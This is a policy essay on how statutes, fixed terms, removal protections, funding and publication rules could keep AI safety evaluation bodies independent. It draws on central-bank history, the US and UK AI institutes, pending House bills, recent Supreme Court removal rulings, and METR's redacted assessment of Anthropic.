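A president may have good reasons to talk to the Fed in a recession, so the number of contacts alone does not measure pressure. Drechsel therefore relies on evidence from late 1971, when Nixon wanted looser monetary policy before the 1972 election. Nixon had appointed his friend Arthur Burns to chair the Fed, and joked at the swearing-in that he hoped Burns would independently conclude that Nixon's views "are the ones that should be followed". The two had 34 contacts in the second half of 1971. Burns wrote in his diary that the president would do anything to be re-elected.

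Votes on the Fed's interest rate committee suggest that Burns gave in. Before the election, 20 of the 22 dissenting votes were for tighter policy than the committee adopted. Between the election and Nixon's resignation, 12 of the 17 dissents were for easier policy. Some historians think instead that Burns sincerely blamed inflation on causes such as trade unions, and his diary does not show which view is right.

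Drechsel uses this episode to identify similar pressure in the rest of his data, with a statistical model of how contacts, interest rates, prices and output move together. When ten extra contacts in a quarter reflect pressure, they cut interest rates by one percentage point at first and eventually raise prices by about 4%. Pressure half as strong as Nixon's for six months would mean about 17 contacts and leave prices about 7% higher after a decade. The pressure does not raise output or lower unemployment.

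The model assumes that pressure lowers interest rates and raises prices, so the only findings are the size and persistence of the price rise and the absence of any gain in output. The results were similar when Drechsel added Lyndon Johnson's pressure on the Fed in the 1960s. Contacts are an incomplete measure of pressure, since a president can also attack the Fed in public. Donald Trump had only nine contacts with the Fed's chair in his first term, but he criticised its decisions loudly and often.

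Nixon did all this without amending the Federal Reserve Act or dismissing Burns. The rules on removing Fed governors, which American courts have recently considered, therefore never applied.

Pressure also raised the public's expectations of inflation far more than an ordinary interest rate cut did. Drechsel attributes this partly to frequent newspaper coverage of the pressure. Visible pressure can therefore damage trust in a body even if its staff resist. People might not believe an AI safety institute's honest report if they knew the White House was managing the institute when the report was published.

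### Turkey's governors

Turkey, one of Romer's six successes, later undid its reform. After a banking crisis in 2001, parliament passed a law that made price stability the central bank's main task and barred it from lending to the government. The next three governors each served a full five-year term. Inflation fell from 68% at the end of 2001 to 9% at the end of 2004.

President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan believed that high interest rates cause inflation, which is the opposite of what most economists think. In July 2018 Turkey moved to a presidential system that weakened parliament. Decrees issued that month let the president appoint the central bank governor on his own and removed the governor's five-year term from the central bank law. Erdoğan then dismissed three governors in 21 months.

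| Governor | Dismissed | Time in office | Before the dismissal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murat Çetinkaya | July 2019 | Just over three years | Kept the main interest rate at 24% |
| Murat Uysal | November 2020 | 16 months | Cut the rate sharply; the lira fell to record lows |
| Naci Ağbal | March 2021 | Under five months | Raised the rate from 10.25% to 19% |

Ağbal had been Erdoğan's finance minister, so Erdoğan had reason to expect his loyalty. Erdoğan dismissed him as central bank governor two days after he raised the interest rate by two percentage points. His successor, Şahap Kavcıoğlu, had criticised high interest rates in a newspaper column, and cut the rate from 19% to 14% between September and December 2021.

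Turkey's annual inflation was 16% in March 2021, 36% that December and 85% in October 2022. Energy and food became more expensive everywhere after Russia invaded Ukraine, but inflation in the euro area peaked at under 11%, so higher world prices explain only a small part of Turkey's inflation.

The worst of the inflation came more than two years after the dismissals began. In October 2019, three months after Çetinkaya's dismissal, inflation fell below 9%, and someone who watched only prices might have concluded that the president had been right.

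After winning re-election in 2023, Erdoğan appointed new leaders at the bank and allowed them to raise the main interest rate, which went from 8.5% to 50% by March 2024. The bank had regained some independence in practice because the president had changed his mind, and he could still reverse that decision.

### Checks and warning signs for an AI safety institute

The cases of Zimbabwe and Turkey suggest that a law protects a public body mainly when somebody other than the government can enforce it. Romer's argument, Binder's figures on checks and balances, and Keefer and Stasavage's work on veto players suggest the same. For the American institute, the enforcer could be a court that will hear a complaint or a congressional committee that can demand documents. If those checks stopped working, a statute would probably not protect the institute on its own.

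The seesaw effect suggests that if a law guaranteeing the institute's right to publish did hold, an administration might send the sensitive testing elsewhere and leave the institute to publish reviews of the models that matter least. Anyone drafting such a law should therefore ask what politicians would turn to instead, as Samper turned from cheap credit to public wages.

Turnover is an easier measure to apply, because counting directors requires no legal expertise or inside information. The American institute has lost three heads since its creation was announced in November 2023: Elizabeth Kelly, Collin Burns and Chris Fall. That is about one a year, roughly the rate at which Argentina replaced its central bank governors between 1950 and 1989. The Commerce Department says it was still hiring Burns. Without him, the rate is about 0.65 a year, still well above the danger level of 0.2 to 0.25.

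Three years is a short period, and heads of new organisations often leave for ordinary reasons. Kelly also left soon after a change of president, and Cukierman and colleagues thought such departures were an especially bad sign, though they had not yet tested the idea. The count cannot show whether any director softened a report, but legislators can use it to decide when to start asking, possibly well before a bad evaluation does any harm.

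The British institute has had no known political removals. This is only partly reassuring, because the same was true of Iceland's central bank in the 1980s, when inflation was 38%.

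## Could a statute, fixed terms and secure funding protect an AI evaluation body?

On June 25, 2026, the House Science Committee voted 29 to 0 for a bill to write CAISI, the American institute, into law. Four days later the Supreme Court made it much harder to protect whoever runs it, ruling that the president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) at will and overturning a 1935 precedent that had protected them and the heads of many similar agencies. Congress can still fund an agency outside the yearly budget, but recent experience suggests that guaranteed money does little for an agency whose head doesn't want to spend it.

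### The bill that passed committee

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced H.R. 9363, the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), on June 18. The official text lists four co-sponsors from both parties, including the committee's chairman, Brian Babin.

The House Science Committee worked from a replacement text, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026). It gives the commerce secretary 60 days to establish the institute inside NIST as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and three months to appoint a director. The director would have to evaluate AI systems and their security, set up a process for voluntary testing agreements, support NIST's work on standards and compare American progress with that of rival countries. The centre would have no power to regulate. Before voting, members added work on AI agents, on explaining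 how models reach their outputs, and on AI that does AI research, according to the committee's record of the meeting.

Several changes made in 2025 and 2026 would have conflicted with such a law. Lutnick could not have renamed the institute or rewritten its task on his own. The director would have to evaluate American systems as well as those from "foreign adversaries", a legal category that includes China, so testing only Chinese models would breach that duty. The director would also join any interagency process on AI policy that the president's office convened, and could send assessments directly to the National Security Council. CAISI could have used both rights in June 2026, when officials with better access to the president decided what to do about Anthropic's models.

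The bill would probably not have prevented the halt on model reviews. Under the bill, the director "may" publish an evaluation but need not, which at least gives the decision to the director rather than White House officials. But the bill sets no term of office and no grounds for dismissal, so a secretary who objected to a publication could replace the director. The centre could also legally test both American and Chinese models and publish only the results for the Chinese ones.

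Other provisions would be just as easy to get around. A seat in every formal process is little help if the president makes the decision outside those processes, and the bill doesn't stop the White House from giving sensitive tests to the NSA.

One clause may even encourage that. It bars any government from using information a company shares with the centre to regulate that company's related activities. This should make developers more willing to cooperate. But if Anthropic had supplied information for CAISI's tests under such a rule, Lutnick might not have been able to use that information for his export controls, which would have given him a reason to get evidence from another agency.

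The text gives nobody a right to sue if the centre neglects its duties, and American courts rarely order an agency to carry out a broad task more diligently. Congress would have to enforce those duties itself, and would receive a yearly report on the centre's budget, priorities and consultations with other agencies.

### A larger draft

Three weeks before the vote, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a much longer discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). Its section on the centre draws on an older bipartisan bill, the Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

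| | H.R. 9363 | Great American AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|
| Host | NIST | Commerce Department, with no place in NIST specified |
| Director | Commerce secretary appoints; no term or removal protection | The same |
| Role | Voluntary tests, research, support for standards | The same, plus licensing the auditors that large developers must hire |
| Authorised money | $20 million a year, fiscal years 2027–2032 | $100 million a year, 2027–2029, plus fees |
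| Publication | Director may publish evaluations | Director must publish periodic summaries of audit findings |
| Expiry | After five years | After three years |

The draft would give the centre some influence over companies. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have to hire a private auditor licensed by the centre, which would review the audits and could refer violations to the attorney general. State attorneys general could also enforce the rules, so that the federal government "isn't a single point of failure" (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, *Frequently Asked Questions*, 2026). Nothing in H.R. 9363 comes as close to creating an enforcer outside the president's control, but state enforcement would cover developers' conduct, not the administration's treatment of the centre.

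The draft also gives the director 27 duties, compared with seven in H.R. 9363. They range from licensing auditors to listing occupations that need AI training. A hostile secretary could keep the centre busy with the harmless duties, so a long list doesn't guarantee a strong mandate.

### Where the proposals stand

The draft would have overridden many state AI laws, so it lost the support of most Democrats. Transformer wrote that this had all but ended its chances of passing in the current Congress, and ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* reported that many observers considered it unlikely to pass. Its sponsors then began introducing it in parts. The Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) announced one part, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. LegiScan's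 *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as H.R. 9925, pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September. Neither H.R. 9363 nor the FRONTIER Act seems to have moved since, including in the month after the November elections. Bills not enacted before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce both.

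In September 2024 the same committee approved an earlier bill, H.R. 9497, which would have created a Center for AI Advancement and Reliability. Obernolte sponsored it with the Democrat Ted Lieu. Tech Policy Press' *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space, and Technology Committee* covers the opening of that debate. Congress Docket's *AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* (2024) lists no action after the committee stage. If Congress had passed the bill, the Trump administration would have inherited a statutory institute in January 2025.

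The next attempt will have more organised support. A group of House members launched a caucus on AI safety on November 19, and seven of its 26 founders are Republicans (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*). One of its leaders, George Whitesides, wrote the H.R. 9363 amendment on AI that does AI research. But any bill needs the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses, and Trump may see little reason to sign a law that limits his control.

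Britain has not held even a committee vote on a statute for its AI institute. In November 2024 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, promised legislation to make the institute an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not run from day to day. No such law had followed by July 2026, when Burnham moved the institute into the Cabinet Office, closer to the prime minister.

### Terms, dismissals and staggered boards

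A fixed term only limits how long an official can stay, unless the law also protects the official from removal. American statutes with this protection usually allow dismissal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". A director protected in this way can publish an unwelcome result and expect to keep the job.

Boards are also better protected if their members' terms end in different years. The Federal Reserve's board has seven governors with staggered 14-year terms, according to Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Blocks President From Firing Federal Reserve Governor Lisa Cook* (2026), so one seat should fall vacant every two years. A president would fill two seats in a four-year term and need most of a second term to appoint a majority. A three-member board with six-year terms would also have a vacancy every two years, but a president could appoint a majority in one term.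 Both calculations assume that members serve full terms, but many Federal Reserve governors leave early, which gives presidents more appointments than intended.

Removal protection would have prevented at most one of the three departures from the American institute, because Kelly and Fall resigned. Burns would have been protected only if he had already taken office, and the Commerce Department disputes that he had. Protection might have mattered more for how directors behaved in office, but nobody can know what reports a more secure director would have published.

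An administration can also avoid having a protected director by not appointing one. The American institute has had an acting head since July 2026. H.R. 9363 sets a deadline for appointing the first director but none for any successor. A law could close that gap by naming the deputy as acting head and setting a deadline for the secretary to choose a replacement.

Britain could fairly easily give its institute this kind of protection, using the Office for Budget Responsibility as a model. The office publishes the official economic forecasts and judges whether the government is meeting its own budget rules, and an act of Parliament has governed it since 2011. The chancellor appoints its chair for five years, but needs the consent of the House of Commons Treasury Committee to appoint or dismiss them. Under a similar rule, a minister would have to persuade a committee of MPs to remove the AI Security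 Institute's director. The governing party usually has a majority on such committees, so the protection would be weakest when that party is united.

### From *Humphrey's Executor* to *Slaughter*

American law is much less accommodating. In 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt dismissed an FTC commissioner, William Humphrey, over policy differences. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935) that Congress could forbid such dismissals because the FTC's work was partly legislative and partly judicial. Congress later protected the heads of dozens of agencies in the same way.

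The Court began to narrow that ruling long before overturning it. In *Seila Law* (2020), it held that Congress could not protect the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, who had a five-year term, from dismissal without cause. It left such protection in place for boards of experts without substantial executive power. In his second term, Trump dismissed dozens of protected board members, including Gwynne Wilcox of the National Labor Relations Board. A lower court reinstated her, but in May 2025 the Supreme Court let her dismissal stand while the case continued. The order distinguished the Federal Reserve as a "uniquely structured, quasi-private entity", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire independent agency heads*.

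The Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* by six votes to three on June 29, 2026. It reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, so anyone who exercises that power must answer to him, and he must be able to dismiss them. Under the Court's test, as explained in the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), an agency exercises executive power when it carries out a congressional mandate "against private parties", for example by issuing binding rules, judging cases or suing in the government's name.

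On the same day, the Court protected the Federal Reserve by five votes to four, holding in *Trump v. Cook* that Congress may limit the removal of its governors and that a president must give them notice of the charges and a chance to answer. Trump had tried to dismiss one governor, Lisa Cook, in August 2025 over allegations of mortgage fraud. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), the majority relied on history. It saw the Federal Reserve as a descendant of the national bank created by the first Congress, and that bank's directors had answered to private shareholders. Cook stayed in office, but the Court did not decide whether the president has sufficient cause to dismiss her.

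The dissenters in *Slaughter* asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should escape the general rule. Anyone who wants to extend the exception can fairly ask the same question, because the majority's answer relies on eighteenth-century history rather than on whether independence is beneficial.

### Could Congress give an AI body what the Federal Reserve has?

As the law stands, Congress almost certainly could not protect the leaders of an AI regulator inside the executive branch from being dismissed at will. A commission that licensed models or fined developers would be acting against private parties, much as the FTC does. AIPolis recommends a seven-member commission with 14-year terms. The terms could stay that long, but a president could dismiss all seven members on his first day. Testing AI models also has no obvious counterpart in the 1790s. The nearest may be setting standards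 for weights and measures. The House asked Thomas Jefferson for a plan for those in 1790, when he was secretary of state and the president could dismiss him at will.

The case for protecting a director from dismissal is stronger if the body only tests and reports. H.R. 9363 gives the centre no regulatory, rulemaking or enforcement authority, and has the commerce secretary appoint its director. The director would therefore probably be an "inferior officer", an official who works under a presidential appointee. The Supreme Court has twice let Congress restrict the dismissal of certain inferior officers, most recently in 1988. It later described this exception as covering those with limited duties and no policymaking or administrative authority.

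A director who runs a staff and advises the White House might not fit that description, and *Slaughter* left the question open. Jones Day (2026) thinks the ruling invites arguments that the president may remove inferior officers and even civil servants. Civil-service protection matters a lot to an institute whose main asset is its technical staff.

The Great American AI Act draft would let the centre license and discipline auditors, which would make it more useful but make its director's protection from dismissal harder to defend in court. Congress could separate testing from licensing, giving the tests to a protected director with no authority over companies and the licensing to someone the president can dismiss.

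Congress can also control procedure. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Court has never questioned general rules on how agencies must act, and that Congress could require Senate confirmation of members, a quorum or a supermajority for decisions. For instance, a five-member board with at most three members from one party could need four votes to withhold a completed evaluation. The president could still dismiss members who refused, but would have to do so openly and find replacements. Such rules can prevent a body from reaching decisions, which is a serious problem when a dangerous model is about to be released.

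Notice rules give weaker protection. By law, a president must give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons before removing an inspector general, an official who investigates waste and misconduct inside an agency. In January 2025, Trump dismissed about 17 of them without doing so. That September, a federal judge ruled that he had broken the law but declined to reinstate them.

A more radical option is to put the testers in the legislative branch. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) investigates federal agencies for Congress. Its head has a 15-year term, and the president cannot dismiss him without Congress. In 1986 the Supreme Court held that an official whom Congress can remove may not execute the laws, so a similar body for AI could test models and report on them but could not license or fine developers. The draft Great American AI Act would have the GAO examine how well developers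 protect their models from theft, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

Even a testing body in Congress would not have settled protection from the president. Trump tried to dismiss Shira Perlmutter, who runs the Copyright Office in the Library of Congress, and the Supreme Court let her stay in the job while she challenged the dismissal, without ruling on whether it was lawful. The body would also have to persuade developers and intelligence agencies to work with it, and it would be further from the people who decide what happens to a model.

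### Who pays, and who can stop paying

H.R. 9363 would authorise $20 million a year, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year and could appropriate less, or nothing. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Congress gave the centre "up to" $10 million for 2026, which is a ceiling with no guaranteed minimum.

Transformer reports that the $20 million figure came from a House rule, under which an introduced bill may not authorise more than a limit set by the Appropriations Committee. Obernolte called the sum insufficient. He offered and then withdrew amendments to raise it to $100 million and to lift the bill's cap of 15 specially paid technical experts. Babin promised to revisit the amount before a floor vote. With $20 million, the centre would have a third more than its present $15 million, which includes a loan,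 but less than a quarter of what the British institute seems to get.

An administration may also refuse to spend what Congress has appropriated. In late August 2025 Trump asked Congress to cancel $4.9 billion of foreign aid, so close to the end of the budget year that the money would expire before Congress had to act. The Supreme Court let him withhold most of it while the dispute continued. This tactic doesn't work on money with no expiry date. The Great American AI Act draft would make the centre's $100 million a year available until spent, though Congress would still have to appropriate it first.

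The Federal Reserve avoids all this because it pays its costs from its own income, mainly interest on the government bonds it holds. An AI institute would have no such income, but Congress could let it draw on another body's, as it did for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Each quarter, the bureau's director requests the money it needs from the Federal Reserve, up to a legal maximum. Payday lenders argued that this violated the Constitution's rule that money may leave the Treasury only through an appropriation. The Supreme Court rejected that argument 7–2 in May 2024. It held that an appropriation need only be a law that identifies a source of public money and the purposes for which the government may spend it.

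Standing funding for an AI evaluation body would therefore be constitutional. But *Seila Law* had left the bureau's director without removal protection, and Trump dismissed him on February 1, 2025. A week later the acting head, Russell Vought, who also ran the White House budget office, told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed no new money for the next quarter because it had enough in reserve. In July Congress cut the legal maximum for the bureau's funding by almost half. The funding was designed to protect the bureau from a hostile Congress and did so fairly well for more than a decade, but it could not stop the bureau's own head from declining money.

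If an AI institute received money only when its director requested it, the director could cut its funding by not asking. A law could reduce this risk by requiring a fixed sum to be transferred automatically each year, so that a director who didn't want the money would have to return it publicly. The director could still spend the money badly.

### Fees from developers

The Great American AI Act draft adds a second source of funding. The director could charge fees to licensed auditors and large developers, up to the centre's costs. The fees would go into a separate Treasury account, which the director could spend from without a further vote in Congress. If CAISI had had such an account in 2026, it would not have needed a temporary loan. But the section that creates the account would expire after three years, so the fees would last only as long as the centre.

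Suppose the centre costs $100 million a year and five developers pay equal shares. Each would owe $20 million, which is 4% of revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold and 0.1% for one with revenue of $20 billion. Charging in proportion to revenue would be fairer, but a company that earned half of the industry's revenue would then provide half of the centre's fee income, and the centre would have reason to worry about that company's financial health and its opinion of the centre.

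The risk that a tester becomes dependent on developers varies with the kind of fee. If developers pay for each test and choose whether to have one, a tester that finds too many faults loses customers. Under a compulsory levy, a company owes the same amount whether its model passes or fails. The draft's fees are closer to a levy, since the director would set them by a formal rule after public comment. But its private auditors would still depend on the developers that choose and pay them, and the centre would have to control this with rules on conflicts of interest.

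Compulsory fees can also give industry influence when the law authorising them comes up for renewal. The US Food and Drug Administration has charged drug companies fees since 1992, and these now fund most of its work reviewing new drugs. The law must be renewed every five years, and before each renewal the agency negotiates its targets, including review deadlines, with the industry. This gives the companies a regular say in how the agency works, which no other group affected by its decisions gets by paying. It doesn't prove that the agency favours companies, since patients also wanted faster reviews.

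An AI institute would probably depend on developers less for fees than for access to their models. A developer that owes a levy cannot withhold it, but under both American texts it could still refuse to let the centre test its models. Mixed funding may be safest, with appropriations paying for core staff and a levy paying for the extra work that large developers create, so that losing either would hurt the centre without closing it.

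### Choosing a host

H.R. 9363 keeps the centre in NIST but says the commerce secretary "may" study moving it. The study is therefore optional, although Transformer describes the bill as calling for it, and would compare only options within the Commerce Department. Two people familiar with the committee's discussions told Transformer that some members had considered the departments of Energy, War or State, partly because Commerce exists to promote economic growth and may therefore find safety warnings inconvenient.

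| Host | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| NIST | Long reputation for neutral measurement; its own review process for publications | Little weight in White House decisions |
| Separate Commerce office | Closer to the secretary; room for licensing work | Same secretary, same interest in promoting American companies |
| Energy | National security expertise, supercomputers and existing agreements with AI companies | More of the work would probably become secret |
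| State or War | Expertise in diplomacy or military use | Testing could become a tool of bargaining or procurement |
| New independent agency | Its own budget and leaders | President could probably dismiss the leaders; slow to build |

Moving the centre to another department would not have stopped the interference of 2026. According to Reuters, Lutnick invited the two White House officials who are co-managing the centre. Any other department head could have done the same, since the president can dismiss any of them. Being in NIST does offer one modest protection, because H.R. 9363 requires the director to follow NIST's internal review procedures for publications where practicable, and an established procedure leaves a record of who changed a report.

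A stronger host could make the centre harder to bypass. If the centre had been part of the Energy Department in June 2026, with more staff cleared for secret work, the White House might have had less reason to give classified testing to the NSA. But the public might still have learned no more about the results. The best host for giving the centre influence inside government may be a poor one for letting it speak candidly to the public.

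An independent agency is no longer the obvious answer after *Slaughter*, because it would mostly offer a separate budget, Senate-confirmed leaders and some distance from a department's other interests. These benefits may not justify the years it would take to build one, and the centre would lose easy access to NIST's laboratories in the meantime.

### A law can protect the wrong task

The main objection to a statute is that it can lock in a poor mandate. AI changes quickly, and a legislature that has agreed on a list of duties may not revise it for a decade. H.R. 9363 shows how soon such a list can become outdated. In the week between its introduction and the committee's vote, members found that it needed additions on AI agents and automated AI research. If Congress had passed the bill as introduced, those subjects would have been left to the director's discretion.

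Drafters can leave room for change. H.R. 9363 lets the director decide which AI systems the law covers, update that definition, and do any other work needed for the centre's broad aims. But the director must coordinate the definition with other agencies, including the White House science office, so an administration that disliked tests of American models could press for a definition that excluded most of those models. The Great American AI Act draft counts a model as "frontier" if its training used more than 10²⁶ calculations. This threshold is harder to manipulate but will miss a dangerous model that needs less computing, so the draft would let the commerce secretary update key definitions by rule.

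Another reply is to schedule a review, which both texts do by making the centre expire. Trahan's office defends a three-year limit on the draft's override of state laws as "forcing Congress to remain engaged". The argument makes sense for the override, because states would regain their powers if Congress did nothing. But inaction would also end the centre's legal basis. If the president signed the draft in January 2027, that would happen in January 2030, a year into the next presidential term, and a new administration could get rid of the centre without winning a vote. H.R. 9363 would postpone the same problem until 2032.

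Even popular laws can get only short-term renewals. The draft would renew a 2015 law that lets companies and agencies share information about cyberattacks without fear of lawsuits. Business groups wanted a more lasting renewal, but in February 2026 Congress extended the law only until the end of September, Cybersecurity Dive reported. A centre that had just published unfavourable findings about a large developer would have less political support.

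A government can review a body's mandate without threatening the body itself. The Bank of Canada and the Canadian government have renewed their agreement on the inflation target about every five years since the 1990s, after the bank publishes research on the alternatives. If they failed to agree, the bank would still exist and keep its governor and income. An AI institute could have a similar review every two or three years, in which outside experts recommend changes to its duties and ministers or legislators have to reply by a set date.

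Norway suspended the Council on Ethics' advice along with a request for a review, and the suspension was still in force a year later. To keep a request for a review from stopping an AI evaluation body's work, a statute could also require the body's existing duties to continue until the legislature adopts new ones.

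## Who should publish the findings, and who should act on them?

In November 2026 METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publicly disagreed with Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but METR thought they might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold for AI that automates research. No public authority in Britain or the United States was responsible for deciding who was right. A statute can keep a testing body in existence, but somebody still has to receive its findings and act on them.

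### Separating the tester from the decider

An ethics-council model for AI, named after the Norwegian body that advised the oil fund, would divide the work between two bodies. An independent institute would test an AI model and send the developer its draft findings so that the company could correct mistakes. The institute would then publish its finding, its reasons and a recommendation, such as that the developer repair a safeguard before release. A separate authority, either a minister or a regulator, would have a fixed period to accept the recommendation, take a milder step or refuse. It would have to publish its reasons unless it accepted in full.

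American transport safety has largely separated these two roles for decades. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and recommends changes, but it cannot ground an aircraft or fine an airline. When it sends a recommendation to the transportation secretary, the secretary must answer in writing within 90 days and give reasons for any refusal.

EU law on genetically modified food has a similar rule. The European Food Safety Authority assesses a product, and the Commission must explain any draft decision that departs from the authority's opinion. But a duty to explain is of little use without a deadline, because the Commission can put off an awkward decision. In 2013 the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had unlawfully failed to act on an application to grow a type of maize, which the authority had first assessed favourably in 2005.

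The main benefit of dividing these roles is that testers have less reason to slant their findings. An institute that could block a release would have to defend the consequences of every block, and it might start to overstate or understate flaws to suit the outcome it wanted. An institute that only reports can leave those consequences to someone else. In the United States after *Slaughter*, its director would also be more likely to keep legal protection from dismissal.

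Whoever decides whether to act also benefits, provided the law lets them cite the consequences of acting as a reason to refuse. A minister could then say that a flaw is real but that withdrawing the model from hospitals would do more harm. Norges Bank largely lacked this option when the question of Microsoft arose in 2025.

Drafters would also have to settle what happens if the decider misses the deadline. If the recommendation takes effect automatically, the decider can't stall, but the institute gains power over companies and effectively becomes a regulator. An American court would probably treat it as one. The weaker option is for the institute to announce that the decider hasn't answered. Either way, 90 days would be too long for AI, because a developer could release a model and start replacing it before the answer arrived.

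### A tester without a decider in Britain

Britain has a strong body for testing AI, but no one has the power to act on what it finds. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee set out this problem in *Guardrails for growth* (November 18, 2026). Seven of the committee's eleven members belong to Labour, the governing party, so this was not an opposition attack.

The committee found ten gaps in the British framework. The government has no statutory power to obtain a model before release and no power to restrict or halt its deployment. Developers don't have to report incidents or produce evidence of safety before release. The committee also noted that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee action when a public assessment differs from a company's own, as happened between METR and Anthropic.

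The report describes the AI Security Institute as "not a regulator" and argues for protecting the voluntary cooperation and skilled staff that have made it useful. The report says that decisions about which risks to accept "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament". Together with the demand for new powers, this amounts to a call for a regulator separate from the institute.

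Leaving enforcement to another body might help the institute keep developers' cooperation. An engineer may talk more freely about a model's weaknesses to a tester than to an official who can fine the company. This advantage would shrink if the institute had to pass on everything it heard.

It is less clear who should decide how to act on the findings. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that many British regulators deal with some of the harms from AI but no single body coordinates them. A minister has the best claim to decide how much risk the public should bear, but may also have bought the model or courted the company that made it. A new regulator would be more independent, but it would need its own protection from political pressure.

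Parliament already uses a mild form of the duty to accept or explain. The government has two months to respond to a select committee's report, so its response to *Guardrails for growth* should arrive by about January 18, 2027. Burnham's four principles of November 30 were a partial answer. He suggested, in the transcript that Byrne published, that the independent experts who check developers might work inside the companies. None of the principles specifies who would decide what to do if those experts found a problem.

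### What readers can conclude from silence

Publication rules matter because people draw conclusions when an institute publishes nothing about a model. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of every 100 models have a serious flaw. An institute tests all 100, catches 80% of the flaws and raises no false alarms, so it finds 16 flawed models and misses 4. It publishes a report only when it finds a flaw.

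Suppose an AI safety institute tests 100 models, 20 of which are flawed, and finds flaws in 16. If it publishes all 16 reports, 4 of the 84 models without a report are flawed, so a hospital that picks one of the 84 at random has a 4.8% chance of getting a flawed model. If officials suppress half of the reports, 12 of the 92 models without a published report are flawed, and the chance rises to 13%.

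| Share of findings published | Models with no report | Flawed models among them | Risk when there is no report |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 84 | 4 | 4.8% |
| Three-quarters | 88 | 8 | 9.1% |
| Half | 92 | 12 | 13% |
| None | 100 | 20 | 20% |

When officials suppress all the findings, the hospital faces the same 20% risk as if nobody had tested the models, even though the government knows about the 16 flawed ones.

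Better tests do little to make up for suppression. A perfect test would catch all 20 flaws, but if officials suppressed half of the findings, 10 of the 90 models without a report would still be flawed. That 11% risk is more than twice what remains when the imperfect institute publishes everything. If a government doubled its institute's budget but kept control of the reports, the extra money would mostly buy information for the government itself.

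Suspicion alone can do the same damage. If the hospital thinks the institute is equally likely to publish every finding or none, it will put the risk at 13% when it sees no report, even if the institute in fact publishes everything. An honest institute therefore needs rules that outsiders can check.

Real tests also raise false alarms. If the test wrongly flagged 5% of the 80 sound models, 4 of its 20 published findings would be wrong, and four developers would lose business over sound models. This is the best reason for letting a company comment on a draft finding before it is published, as the Norwegian council did.

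### Deadlines

The simplest protection is a legal duty to publish each result by a set date. H.R. 9363, the House bill on CAISI, contains no such duty. *The AI Regulatory Commission* (Sunstein, 2026) comes closer, suggesting that a new five-member commission might have to report on the risks of AI within 90 days of its creation. A single report would be useful, but an institute needs a deadline for every test.

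The deadline for publishing a report should run from an event ministers don't control, such as the model's release. If it runs from the day officials approve the report, they can delay publication indefinitely by not approving it.

A publication deadline can leave time to fix security flaws. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in software, gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw and then normally publishes it even if no fix exists. An institute could do the same with a new jailbreak, since a developer can often block one. This approach works badly for a model that gives real help with building a weapon, especially an open-weight model, because no one can recall the copies. The institute could then publish its conclusion on time and leave out the technical details.

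### Who decides what to leave out?

METR's second publication of November 5 shows the difficulty. Anthropic had given METR wide access to internal data so it could judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR thought AI had caused most of the acceleration, but was very unsure of this.

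Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which states that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still give its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and list the kinds of important evidence it could not discuss, so readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing. CAISI had no such arrangement when officials halted its model reviews in June 2026.

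Anthropic argues in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some safety information would help malicious people or is commercially sensitive, and that evaluators with deep access can give the public reasoned conclusions instead. But the public can't check those conclusions, and the argument would be more convincing if the field had agreed methods. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that nobody has a settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. She thinks talk of "auditing" and "verifying" is premature, and that experts can't develop standards if they have to rely on judgements they can't inspect.

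The METR assessment supports her. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to combine them. Other experts might have read the evidence differently, but they never saw it. METR had to ask for trust because it had no shared rules to appeal to, as an accountant does when signing off a company's books.

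The company being assessed also decided what to remove, saying that the information could accelerate other developers. That may be partly a safety argument, since faster competitors could make AI more dangerous, but any firm would also prefer to withhold information that helps its competitors. The equivalent danger with a public institute is that a minister could suppress an embarrassing finding by calling it a security risk.

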